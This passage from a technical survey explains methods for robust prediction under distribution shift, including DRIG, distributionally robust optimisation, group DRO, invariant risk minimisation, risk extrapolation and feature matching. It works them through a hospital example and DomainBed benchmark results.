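where the weights $\omega_e$ add up to 1. It includes anchor regression as a special case. The theory assumes that one environment is the least disturbed, with smaller noise in every direction than the others.

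Hospital A is the least disturbed in the example, and its risk is the lower one under every rule. With equal weights, the formula turns into the ordinary risk in an imaginary hospital whose noise variance is $0.1+0.1\gamma$. The best weight on the lab reading is then

$$w=\frac{1}{1.1+0.1\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=1$, this is pooled least squares again. Setting $\gamma=9$ gives the equal weights that are best for $V=1$, and protecting against the new hospital requires $\gamma=99$. DRIG uses the difference between A and B to identify the lab reading as the variable to guard against. The analyst still has to decide how much worse than B a future analyser might be.

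### Balls around the training distribution

Most work on distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) does without a causal model. The analyst picks a distance $D$ between distributions and a radius $\rho$, and minimises the worst-case risk over the ball

$$\{P:\ D(P,P_0)\le\rho\}$$

around the training distribution $P_0$. Common choices for $D$ are divergences such as Kullback–Leibler, the distance behind the s-value. The ball then contains every sufficiently mild reweighting of the training population.

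Shen and colleagues object that a ball extends equally in all directions, whereas real shifts tend to occur in only some directions. To include one hospital whose data differ greatly from the training data, the analyst has to enlarge the ball until it also contains many populations that will never occur.

In the hospital example, suppose an analyst has only the records of hospital B, with all variables normally distributed, and wants a ball that just reaches a hospital with $v=1$. The radius is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two hospitals, which is 0.56. But the ball also contains populations where the analyser is as accurate as in B and the variance of $e$, the part of the severity that $X_1$ does not explain, is 3.3 times as large. For any linear rule, the expected squared error in the worst population in the ball is 3.3 times the rule's error in B. Since this factor is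 the same for all rules, their ranking does not change, and DRO returns ordinary least squares on B, with a weight of 0.77 on the lab reading. A larger radius raises the factor but never alters the rule. At $v=1$ this rule has an error of 0.64, compared with 0.50 for equal weights. The factor is exactly the same for every rule because of the normal data, linear rules and squared error, but the underlying problem is more general, since the ball contains no information about which mechanism is likely to change.

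Other versions of DRO use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far cases must move to turn one population into another. A Wasserstein ball can include feature values that nobody has observed, and minimising the worst-case loss over it is closely related to adversarial training. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts*, warn that a ball wide enough to hold the real shift can make a classifier give every class the same probability. They change the distance to give more weight to changes in features whose link to the outcome is stable, which makes the ball narrow in those directions. Their algorithm learns these weights by comparing a model's losses across environments, so it needs data from several environments, as the invariance methods do.

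### Group DRO

Instead of a distance, an analyst can use knowledge of which feature is spurious. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into groups and consider every population that mixes these groups in some proportion. The worst mixture always consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so the objective is

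$$\min_\theta\max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big].$$

The algorithm keeps a weight for every group. At each training step, it multiplies a group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's current loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and uses them to scale the network's update. Groups that the network handles badly count more in the updates until it improves on them. The reweighting adds less than 5% to the running time for a given number of passes through the data.

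With hospitals A and B as the groups, group DRO puts all the weight on B, because B has the higher error under every rule. The resulting rule is again least squares on B, and its error in the new hospital is 5.97. DRIG can extrapolate beyond the training environments, but group DRO protects only against changes in their proportions, and no mixture of A and B contains an analyser worse than B's.

This suits problems in which the difficult cases exist but are rare. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Of its 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. The table gives a standard image network's test accuracy on its worst group.

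| Training on Waterbirds | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Best settings found | 63.7% | 91.4% |

With standard settings, the network fits every training image perfectly, so group DRO has no loss left to reduce in any group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, group DRO gave no improvement under these settings. A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the perfect fit. Ordinary training then does poorly on the rare group, while group DRO remains accurate on it. With the best settings, accuracy over all images fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

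Later work reduced the apparent advantage of group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues had already reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds by sampling every group equally often, although this method failed on a language task. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) that balancing the groups or classes matched the best methods of the time, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. Group labels mattered mostly for choosing between trained models and much less during training. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared group DRO with retraining only a network's last layer on a small balanced sample. Group DRO generally corrected the network more strongly but took longer to train.

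The makeup of a group can also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested methods on a version of Waterbirds where the mix of species within the rare group differs between training and test, and most of the existing ones lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy. Londschien adds that group DRO favours noisy environments. If patients' outcomes are harder to predict at one hospital, that hospital has the highest loss under any rule and dominates the training, even though no rule could do much better there.

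### What the analyst has to supply

| Method | Required from the analyst | Shifts covered | Weight on the lab reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal predictor | The causes, or environments that reveal them | Any change that leaves the outcome's mechanism alone | 0 |
| Anchor regression | An exogenous anchor and a strength | Changes in means, in directions seen in training | 0.83 at any strength |
| DRIG | A least disturbed environment and a strength | Changes in means and variances, in directions seen in training | 0.50 at $\gamma=9$ |
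| Divergence ball | A distance and a radius | Any reweighting within the radius | 0.77, from B alone |
| Group DRO | A group label for every training case | New proportions of the same groups | 0.77 |

Group labels are the easiest of these requirements to meet, since an analyst can usually tell whether a photograph shows land or water, but they give the least protection against anything new. A distance and a radius are easy to write down but hard to justify, because a hospital manager can't tell what a divergence of 0.56 means for next year's patients. The causal methods make the strongest assumption, that future shifts act through the same channels as past ones. If that is true, they protect against larger shifts than those at any hospital in the data. But if a new treatment changes how the toxin works, and A and B never differed in this respect, a larger $\gamma$ in DRIG makes predictions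 worse by moving weight away from the lab reading.

### Letting part of the relationship change

A new treatment changes the distribution of the outcome given its causes, which rules out full invariance. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, require only one part of the relationship to be fixed. For a label $Y$ and a subset $S$ of the features, they assume that

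$$P(Y^e=y\mid X^e_S=x)=\rho_y\big(x,\psi^e(x)\big).$$

The function $\rho_y$ is the same in every environment, but $\psi^e$ may change. Since $\psi^e$ does not involve the label, the analyst can estimate it in a new environment without knowing any outcomes there.

Suppose that among patients who received a certain dose of the toxin, the lab reading averages 8 in the severely ill and 3 in the others, at every hospital. A new hospital uses a treatment that changes how often this dose leads to severe illness, and its patients who received the dose have an average reading of 5. The share $p$ who are severely ill must satisfy $8p+3(1-p)=5$, so $p=0.4$, which can be calculated without diagnosing any of these patients. Random noise in the readings increases the number of patients needed but does not bias the estimate. A systematic error does bias it. If the new hospital's analyser reads one unit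 too high, the average becomes 6 and the estimate becomes 0.6.

Goddard and Xiang tested a classifier based on this idea, using simulated data and measurements from a light tunnel, an optical apparatus in which experimenters can change one component at a time. The classifier outperformed the standard and invariance-based methods they compared it with.

Unlabelled patients would help in the original hospital example too. The difference $X_2-X_1$ has a variance of $1+v$, which the new hospital can estimate without knowing how ill anyone is, and the best weight on the lab reading is one divided by this variance. With a hundred patients, the standard error of the estimate would be about 14% of the variance. This approach assumes that the variance of $e$ stays fixed. If it changed as well, the hospital could not tell whether a change in the variance of $X_2-X_1$ came from the analyser or the patients.

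### Choosing the strength

Without data from the new environment, the analyst has to choose $V$, $\gamma$ or $\rho$. Bühlmann (2020), in *Rejoinder*, writes that there is "no fully satisfactory proposal yet" for $\gamma$ and offers two suggestions. An analyst who knows how large future shifts may be, relative to those in the data, can set $\gamma$ accordingly. Otherwise, the analyst can leave out one environment at a time and choose the value that gives the lowest worst-case error on the environments left out. This second approach assumes that the new environment lies within the range of the old ones, and an analyst worried about larger shifts doubts that assumption. It does not work with only two hospitals, because leaving one out removes the difference that $\gamma$ multiplies.

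Londschien, Burger and colleagues had both problems with the intensive-care data. When they left out one database at a time and chose $\gamma$ by average error, they typically got a value between 1 and 4. That was reasonable for similar hospitals but too low for the most unusual ones, where protection helped most. Choosing $\gamma$ by the error on the worst database was unreliable, because some databases are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to any shift. Prior knowledge of the shift was not enough either, because the best $\gamma$ for linear models also depended on the ordinary penalty on large coefficients. Making that penalty ten times as strong reduced the best $\gamma$ to about a tenth, which the theory does not predict.

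Too much protection can also destroy useful information. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) varied how strongly a neural network was pushed to make its internal features similar across image styles. Accuracy on a new style peaked at a moderate strength and collapsed at high ones, because the network lost information about the labels as well as the styles.

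An analyst who knows more about the coming shift can protect against it more specifically. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) describes a targeted form of anchor regression in which the analyst specifies the shift's expected average and spread. A hospital that knows its new analyser reads about one unit high can then prepare for that error instead of for errors in both directions. Shen and colleagues give a version of DRIG that sets the strength using data from the new environment.

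Even a few local records can help more than a well-chosen $\gamma$. For the Chinese children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 of the hospital's patients predicted creatinine as well as the anchor models trained on the six main intensive-care databases.

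## Training neural networks to use invariant features

The methods described so far work with inputs that mean something on their own, such as a dose or a lab reading. In images, the same pixel can show a cow's ear in one photograph and grass in the next, so no subset of pixels is likely to have a stable relationship with the label. There are also too many subsets to test, since even an image of 14 by 14 pixels with two colour channels has 392 inputs and about $10^{118}$ subsets. Text has the same problem because a question about money and a question about drug doses can require the same arithmetic but share hardly any words.

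Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causal relationships hold between the objects in front of the camera rather than between pixels. A method for images therefore has to find invariance in quantities computed from the pixels. A function $\Phi$ that computes such quantities is called a representation. In a neural network, the earlier layers usually compute the representation, and the last layer $w$ turns it into a prediction. The analyst trains the network to construct invariant features instead of choosing among given ones.

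### From a two-level problem to a penalty

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for a representation on which the same last layer is optimal in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

With squared loss and no restriction on $w$, the constraint means that the average outcome given the representation is the same in every environment. Invariant causal prediction also requires the errors to have the same distribution across environments. IRM drops that requirement because the noise in $Y$ often differs between them.

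The problem has two levels, since every change to $\Phi$ changes which last layer is best in each environment. Solving it exactly is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a smooth penalty that measures how badly $w$ violates the equations that define the least-squares solution. They did not use the distance between $w$ and the best last layer in each environment because that distance can rise as the representation approaches the solution. For example, if the representation passes on $X_1$ and a scaled-down $cX_2$, least squares compensates for a smaller $c$ with a larger coefficient. The distance therefore grows as $c$ shrinks, then drops to zero at $c=0$, so training by small steps would move away from the solution.

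This still left a loophole. A network could shrink the representation and enlarge $w$ to match, which reduces the penalty without changing any prediction. Fixing $w$ closes the loophole, and for linear predictors Arjovsky and colleagues prove that $w$ can simply be the number 1. The network $f$ then produces the whole prediction, and the practical objective, called IRMv1, is

$$\min_f\sum_e\left[R_e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

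The penalty is zero if scaling all predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error in any environment. For squared loss, the derivative of the error with respect to this scaling is $-2\,\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)(Y-f(X))]$. Pooled least squares on hospitals A and B does not make it zero, because the predictions would fit A better if they were all 4% larger and B better if they were all 1.4% smaller. Xin and colleagues show that adversarial training has a similar implicit penalty, but for changes to the input.

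### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated IRM on an artificial task that became the standard example. They labelled handwritten digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which limited accuracy from shape alone to 75%. They also coloured each digit red or green, so that the colour matched the label for 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test.

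| Accuracy | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

A network trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and was much less accurate than random guessing when the correlation between colour and label reversed. A network trained with invariant risk minimization (IRM) came close to the accuracy of one that received no colour information.

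However, the comparison favoured IRM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that its settings came from a random search that picked the network with the highest minimum accuracy over all three environments, including the test environment. When they repeated the experiment with random settings and squared loss, IRM still beat ordinary training by a wide margin. But when they chose the network by its training objective, its test error was notably worse than that of always predicting zero, which is halfway between the two labels.

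### A false solution in the hospital data

IRMv1 can also fail when the data are unlimited and the optimisation is perfect. Take a linear rule $aX_1+bX_2$ for the hospital example, and write $s=a+b$ for the total effect of $X_1$ on the prediction, including its effect through the lab reading. In a hospital where $X_1$ has variance $q$ and the analyser noise has variance $v$, the penalty is zero if

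$$s(1-s)\,q+b-b^2(1+v)=0.$$

Hospital A ($q=1$, $v=0.1$) and hospital B ($q=4$, $v=0.3$) give two equations in two unknowns, with four solutions. The last column assumes that $X_1$ varies as much in the new hospital as in B.

| Rule | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Error in A | Error in B | Error in new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Causal rule | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
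| Mostly the lab reading | −0.035 | 0.968 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 9.38 |
| Lab reading minus dose | −0.901 | 0.968 | 0.97 | 3.76 | 12.85 |
| Pooled least squares (penalty above zero) | 0.167 | 0.833 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 6.97 |

Among the four rules with zero penalty, the IRMv1 objective is lowest for the one with the lowest training error, which relies almost entirely on the lab reading. That rule does even worse than least squares in the new hospital. A stronger penalty would worsen performance there, because it moves the solution from least squares towards this rule.

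The rule incurs no penalty because two faults cancel. It captures only 93% of the effect of $X_1$, which favours scaling its predictions up, but it also includes noise from the analyser, which favours scaling them down. Doses vary more in hospital B and its analyser is noisier, and the two effects balance there as they do in A. If all variables are normally distributed, the average severity of patients with a given prediction equals that prediction in both hospitals, so the rule satisfies even the original IRM constraint. The only sign of a problem is that the rule's errors are larger in B, a difference that IRM ignores by design.

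Adding a third hospital usually removes the false solution. The false solution remains only if the new hospital satisfies $v=(1+2q)/30$, which is the straight line through A and B on a plot of $v$ against $q$. A hospital halfway between A and B, with $q=2.5$ and $v=0.2$, would therefore not remove it. A hospital with B's patients and A's analyser ($q=4$, $v=0.1$) would leave only the causal rule and the zero rule, and the causal rule has the lower error.

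Even then, the penalty needs a large weight. Least squares on all three hospitals has a total error of 0.43 and a total penalty of 0.058, while the causal rule has an error of 3 and no penalty. Least squares therefore has the better score until $\lambda$ exceeds about 45.

### How many environments are enough

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a linear predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments if the training environments are numerous and varied enough. For $d$ inputs and a representation of rank $r$ (roughly, with $r$ independent features), their theorem requires more than

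$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

environments in "general position", a condition that rules out coincidences like the line through A and B. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For two inputs and a representation of rank 1, it requires more than three environments, although three are enough in the hospital example. For 392 inputs and a representation of rank 10, it requires at least 422. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments.

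In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found exactly how many environments IRM needs to exclude spurious features in a particular model of classification. In this model, the core features have the same distribution given the label in every environment, while the average of each of the $d_e$ spurious features given the label can change. If the observed inputs are a linear mixture of these features, the optimal solution to IRM uses only the core features when there are more than $d_e$ environments, and uses spurious features otherwise.

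With too few environments, IRM can treat a combination of spurious features as invariant. Suppose that one spurious feature differs from its overall average by 1 unit in the direction of the label in the first environment and by 3 in the second, and that another differs by 3 and then by 1. Each feature's relationship with the label changes, but the sum of the features differs from its average by 4 units in both environments. If the noise in the sum is also the same, the best coefficient on the sum is the same in both environments, and IRM treats the sum as an invariant feature. A third environment could break this pattern, but photographs may contain thousands of spurious features, and few datasets have thousands of environments.

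Two hospitals are not enough in the hospital example, even though it has one spurious feature and two hospitals would meet this threshold. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that the variance of the core features is the same in every environment, but $X_1$ varies more in B than in A. If $X_1$ had the same variance in both, the equations above would leave only the causal rule and the zero rule.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more discouraging result for non-linear networks by constructing one that uses only core features near the training data and all features elsewhere. Its penalty is almost zero, and it matches the ideal invariant predictor on all but a tiny share of training cases. With 1,000 spurious dimensions, that share can be less than one in $10^{13}$, so no realistic dataset would reveal the difference. In an environment far enough from the training data, the network behaves like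 one trained in the ordinary way, and if the spurious correlations reverse there strongly enough, it gets nearly every case wrong. The theorem shows that such networks exist and that IRM's objective does not rule them out, but it does not show that training finds them.

Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 can fail to learn an invariant predictor even with more training environments. They reduced Coloured MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. When the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, the only useful predictor that satisfies the original IRM constraint gives 0.8 or −0.8 according to shape. IRMv1 with a very strong penalty also uses colour, giving about 0.96 when both bits point to $+1$ and 0.29 when only shape does.

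| Half the mean squared error | Colour agrees 80% | Colour agrees 75% | Colour agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very strong penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

When the predictor outputs 0.29, the average label is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other, so the predictor is not invariant. The IRMv1 penalty does not detect this because it only measures whether scaling all predictions together would reduce the loss, and the errors at 0.29 cancel those at 0.96. Adding any number of environments in which colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time leaves the solution unchanged.

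Finite samples cause the opposite problem. Even an invariant relationship looks slightly different in each sample, so an infinitely strong penalty can leave only the zero predictor. This happened when Kamath and colleagues changed the percentages in three environments by half a point or less. The penalty must be strong enough to exclude spurious features but weak enough to tolerate sampling noise, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to set it. These theoretical objections are consistent with later benchmarks, in which IRM rarely beat ordinary training.

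### Equal errors in every environment

IRM ignores the size of the errors, which was the one warning sign in the hospital example. Risk extrapolation (REx) relies on it. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, train a model to have low errors that are also similar across environments. One version extends group DRO by allowing negative weights in the mixture of the environments' risks:

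$$\min_f\ \max_{\sum_e\lambda_e=1,\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}\ \sum_e\lambda_e R_e(f).$$

If $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero, REx is the same as group DRO. If it is −3.5, the worst combination of the risks in A and B is $4.5R_B-3.5R_A$, which for the best rules equals the risk in an imaginary hospital with $v=1$. The resulting rule gives both features a weight of 0.5, as DRIG does with $\gamma=9$. As $\lambda_{\min}$ falls further, the weight on the lab reading approaches zero. Only the causal rule has exactly equal errors in A and B, so REx can identify it from two hospitals.

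Researchers mostly use a version that adds a multiple of the risks' variance to the sum of the risks. According to *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022), Krueger and colleagues found this easier to optimise. But it can need a very large multiplier. For a rule that gives the lab reading a weight $b$ and $X_1$ the remaining $1-b$, the errors in A and B differ by $0.2b^2$, so their variance is only $0.01b^4$. Reducing $b$ to 0.5 requires a multiplier of 320, and reducing it to 0.1 requires 88,000.

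REx also assumes that every environment is equally hard to predict. Suppose that $e$, the part of the severity that $X_1$ does not explain, has variance 1 in A and 2 in B. The causal rule's errors are then 1 and 2, and no linear rule has equal errors. The rule with the most similar errors puts a weight of 0.83 on the lab reading, which REx was supposed to avoid using. IRM would still accept the causal rule. Krueger and colleagues warn that REx can make a model equally bad everywhere when some cases are inherently noisier. However, REx can also help when only the distribution of the features changes. The original IRM constraint has no effect in that case, since using all the features is already invariant.

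### Matching features across domains

An older approach, also called domain invariant projection (DIP), trains the representation to have the same distribution in the labelled training data as in unlabelled data from the environment, or domain, where the model will be used. This comparison does not include the outcome.

DIP can fail when the class proportions differ between the training and new domains. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which half the training cases are positive but 90% of the new ones are. An accurate classifier predicts "positive" for half the training cases. If its features have the same distribution in the new domain, it also predicts "positive" for half the new cases, so it can be right about at most 60% of them. (They put the limit at 20%, but all the positive predictions and a fifth of the negative ones could be correct.) Ordinary training would have worked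 in the new domain without adjustment.

A feature's distribution can also match across environments while its relationship to the label reverses. In Coloured MNIST, about half the digits are red in every environment, so the distribution of colour matches, but colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 10% in another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, call this a label-flipping feature. DIP cannot detect it without labels from the new domain.

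Matching within each class is safer. Wu and colleagues define conditionally invariant components as features $\phi(X)$ that satisfy

$$P^{(m)}\big(\phi(X)\mid Y=y\big)=P^{\text{new}}\big(\phi(X)\mid Y=y\big)$$

for every class $y$ and every training domain $m$. An analyst with several labelled domains can look for such features by penalising differences between the domains within each class, a method called the conditional invariant penalty (CIP). In Coloured MNIST, this would reject colour, because the share of red digits within a class differs between the two training environments, and keep shape. The analyst still has to assume that what is invariant across the training domains will be invariant in the new one.

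Bin Yu co-wrote the paper, which traces the idea of using differences between datasets partly to the stability principle in PCS. In PCS terms, the target is the distribution of a feature within a class, and the perturbations are the domains.

Wu and colleagues find three uses for these components. One is to correct for changes in how common the classes are. For example, a classifier built on them might flag 90% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones in every hospital. If it flags 48% of patients in a new hospital, then 40% of the patients there must be severe cases. The analyst can reweight the training data to match that proportion.

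The components can also be used to detect when another method has failed. If the classifier built on them is wrong about 10% of the new cases, and a DIP classifier disagrees with it on half of all the new cases, the DIP classifier must be wrong about at least 40%. This check requires no labels from the new domain, provided that the components are invariant.

Finally, the invariant components can keep DIP from learning flipped features. Wu and colleagues' algorithm JointDIP matches DIP's features together with these components. In Coloured MNIST, colour and shape point to the same class for 70% of images when colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, but for only 30% when it agrees 10% of the time. Looking at colour and shape together therefore reveals a change that colour alone does not show. The paper proves that JointDIP makes label flipping less likely under certain causal models.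 This is useful in practice because CIP tends to discard useful features, while DIP often predicts better but sometimes does much worse than ordinary training.

Matching within classes suits problems where the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, but it can fail where a feature causes the outcome. In the hospital example, doses vary more in B, so patients with a given severity have a different range of $X_1$ in B than in A. CIP would therefore reject the causal feature, and also the lab reading, because the analysers differ. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a similar result for a model in which the distribution of the inputs changes but their relationship to the label does not. In that model, matching within classes almost always rules out every useful representation.

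### Learning from pairs

The methods above use differences between environments to infer what a model should ignore. Sometimes an analyst can show this directly with two inputs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as images of the same bird against two backgrounds. *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017) adds a penalty for the variance of the prediction, or of the loss, among inputs that show the same object and have the same label.

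A hospital could create such a pair by running one blood sample through its analyser twice. The two readings differ only in the noise $n$, so the variance of the prediction for a given patient is $b^2v$. With pairs from A and B, where $v$ averages 0.2, the penalised regression gives the lab reading a weight of

$$b=\frac{1}{1.2+0.2\lambda}.$$

The weight is 0.5 at $\lambda=4$ and 0.1 at $\lambda=44$. The pairs show that the lab reading is unreliable even if they all come from a single hospital, whereas IRM and REx cannot detect this with data from only one hospital.

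Bai, Currie and colleagues (2026), in *GRIT*, remove the unwanted variation instead of penalising it. They start from the features of an already trained network, compute the difference $\delta_j$ between the two members of each of $k$ pairs, and form the matrix

$$\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k\delta_j\delta_j^\top.$$

Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the pairs differ most. GRIT deletes the first $r$ of these directions from the features and trains a predictor on what remains. In the repeated blood tests, the pairs differ only in the lab reading, so deleting that direction leaves the causal rule.

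Whether a method removes differences or penalises them matters most when the pairs are imperfect. Two photographs of a bird may differ slightly in its pose as well as in the background. A variance penalty discourages the model from using either, whereas GRIT can delete the large difference and keep the small one. If the pairs are poor, however, GRIT can delete something useful. For example, if the hospital takes the second blood sample a week later and some patients' illness has changed a lot by then, the leading direction will partly reflect severity itself.

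Bai and colleagues also bound the error in a new environment. They assume that some stable directions in the features have a fixed relationship with the label. The error of a linear predictor $w$ is then at most

$$R_{\text{train}}(w)+C(w)+\rho\,\lVert P_{\mathcal U}w\rVert,$$

where $C(w)$ is the effect of a change in how the stable features are distributed, $\rho$ is the size of the shift in the unstable directions $\mathcal U$, and the last factor measures how much the predictor relies on those directions. Pairs help only with the last term. Once there are enough pairs, the part of the error that comes from estimating the unstable directions shrinks roughly with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many. It also depends on the weakest difference that the pairs represent. A thousand pairs with different backgrounds reveal nothing about camera angle.

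On versions of Coloured MNIST and Waterbirds, GRIT raised average accuracy under shift with each of eight training objectives. In 15 of 16 comparisons, it also beat a consistency penalty that used the same pairs. UrbanCars has two spurious features, the background and an object that tends to appear with the car. Combining pairs that vary the background with pairs that vary the object gave higher accuracy on the worst group than using either kind alone.

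Pairs are harder to make for text, because changing the wording often changes the meaning. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, used a language model to reduce reasoning problems to their logical structure and write four versions of each, set in mathematics, medicine, law and science. They then trained a smaller model, LLaMA-2-7B, on these groups of four. At each step, they compared the parameter updates computed from the four versions and shrank those that differed, multiplying each parameter's update by $e^{-\tau V}$, where $V$ is the variance of that update across the versions.

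Accuracy on problems unlike those in training was 79.4%, compared with 65.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 73.2% for the best alternative. The factor depends heavily on the scale of the updates. At the paper's setting of $\tau=0.5$, a variance of 1 reduces an update by 39%, but a variance of 0.01 reduces it by only 0.5%. The method also depends on the language model preserving the logic when it rewrites a problem. Accuracy was about two points lower with an open model in place of GPT-4.5.

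### When a penalty removes only the shortcut

The analyst must choose the strength of each of these penalties, and too strong a penalty can destroy the features the analyst wants to keep. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) worked out when some strength will remove a spurious feature, or shortcut, and keep a stable one. They use mathematics from the physics of magnets, where magnetisation can vanish at a critical temperature.

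Their simplest model has one feature and two layers, so that the coefficient on the feature is a product $\beta=w\theta$. Let $a$ be the strength of the feature's relationship with the outcome, $\gamma$ its sensitivity to the environment, $\mu$ the usual small penalty on large weights, and $m$ the curvature of the loss. A penalty of strength $\lambda_2$ acts on the inner weight $w$, and one of strength $\lambda_4$ acts on the coefficient $\beta$. After training,

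$$|\beta|=\frac{\max\big(0,\ |a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\big)}{m+\lambda_4\gamma}.$$

Raising $\lambda_2$ eventually makes the numerator exactly zero, whereas raising $\lambda_4$ only enlarges the denominator. The table gives example coefficients with one penalty applied at a time, using $\mu=0.1$ and $m=1$. The shortcut has $a=0.8$ and $\gamma=1$, and the stable feature has $a=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.1$.

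| Strength | Shortcut, penalty on $w$ | Stable feature, penalty on $w$ | Shortcut, penalty on $\beta$ | Stable feature, penalty on $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The penalty on $w$ removes a feature completely once the penalty's strength reaches $(a^2/\mu-\mu)/\gamma$, which is 6.3 for the shortcut and 24 for the stable feature. Any strength between these values removes only the shortcut, but by the time the shortcut disappears, the stable feature has lost over 40% of its coefficient. By this analysis, matching the average features across environments works like the penalty on $w$, and matching only their covariances works like the penalty on $\beta$. Experiments with small networks, including one based on MNIST, agreed with the predictions.

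There is no such range if the stable feature is only weakly related to the outcome or too sensitive to the environment. The sensitivity $\gamma$ is also hard to determine because, as Wang and colleagues note, a finite number of training environments is not enough without further assumptions. In practice, $\gamma$ depends on what the penalty compares. A penalty that compares feature distributions would treat $X_1$ in the hospital example as sensitive because doses vary more in B, even though a given dose has the same effect on severity in both hospitals.

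## How invariance methods perform on real distribution shifts

For years, researchers tested methods for handling distribution shift on different datasets, with different networks and different amounts of tuning, so it was unclear which methods worked. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared fourteen algorithms under equal conditions. Its testbed, DomainBed, became the usual reference in debates over whether these methods beat ordinary training by empirical risk minimization (ERM).

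### DomainBed

DomainBed contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains. Coloured MNIST and Rotated MNIST are artificial. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet mix styles such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita has pictures of wild animals taken by cameras at different locations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time, trained models on the others and tested them on the held-out domain.

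The researchers tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm, including ERM, on every test domain. They repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 58,000 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for some of the algorithms, under three ways of choosing among the 20 combinations.

| Average accuracy (%) | Chosen on held-out data from the training domains | Chosen by leaving out one training domain at a time | Chosen on data from the test domain |
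|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| DANN | 66.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| REx | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |

CORAL matches the means and covariances of the network's features across domains. DANN trains the features so that a second network, trained to predict the domain from them, does poorly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote that no method beat ERM by more than one point, although CORAL beats it by 1.8 points in the middle column of their table. None of the improvements was statistically significant, but a test with three repetitions can detect only fairly large improvements.

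Accuracy depended more on the network than on the algorithm. Replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points. Some earlier papers had used the smaller network, which partly explains why DomainBed's ERM also beat most published results.

The averages make IRM and REx look a little worse than they were on most datasets. Nearly all of IRM's deficit in the first column comes from DomainNet, where it scored 33.9% and ERM scored 40.9%. Over the other six datasets, ERM averaged 70.9%, REx 71.0% and IRM 70.6%. These results still give no reason to prefer the invariance methods, which are harder to tune.

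### Why the tuning data decide the comparison
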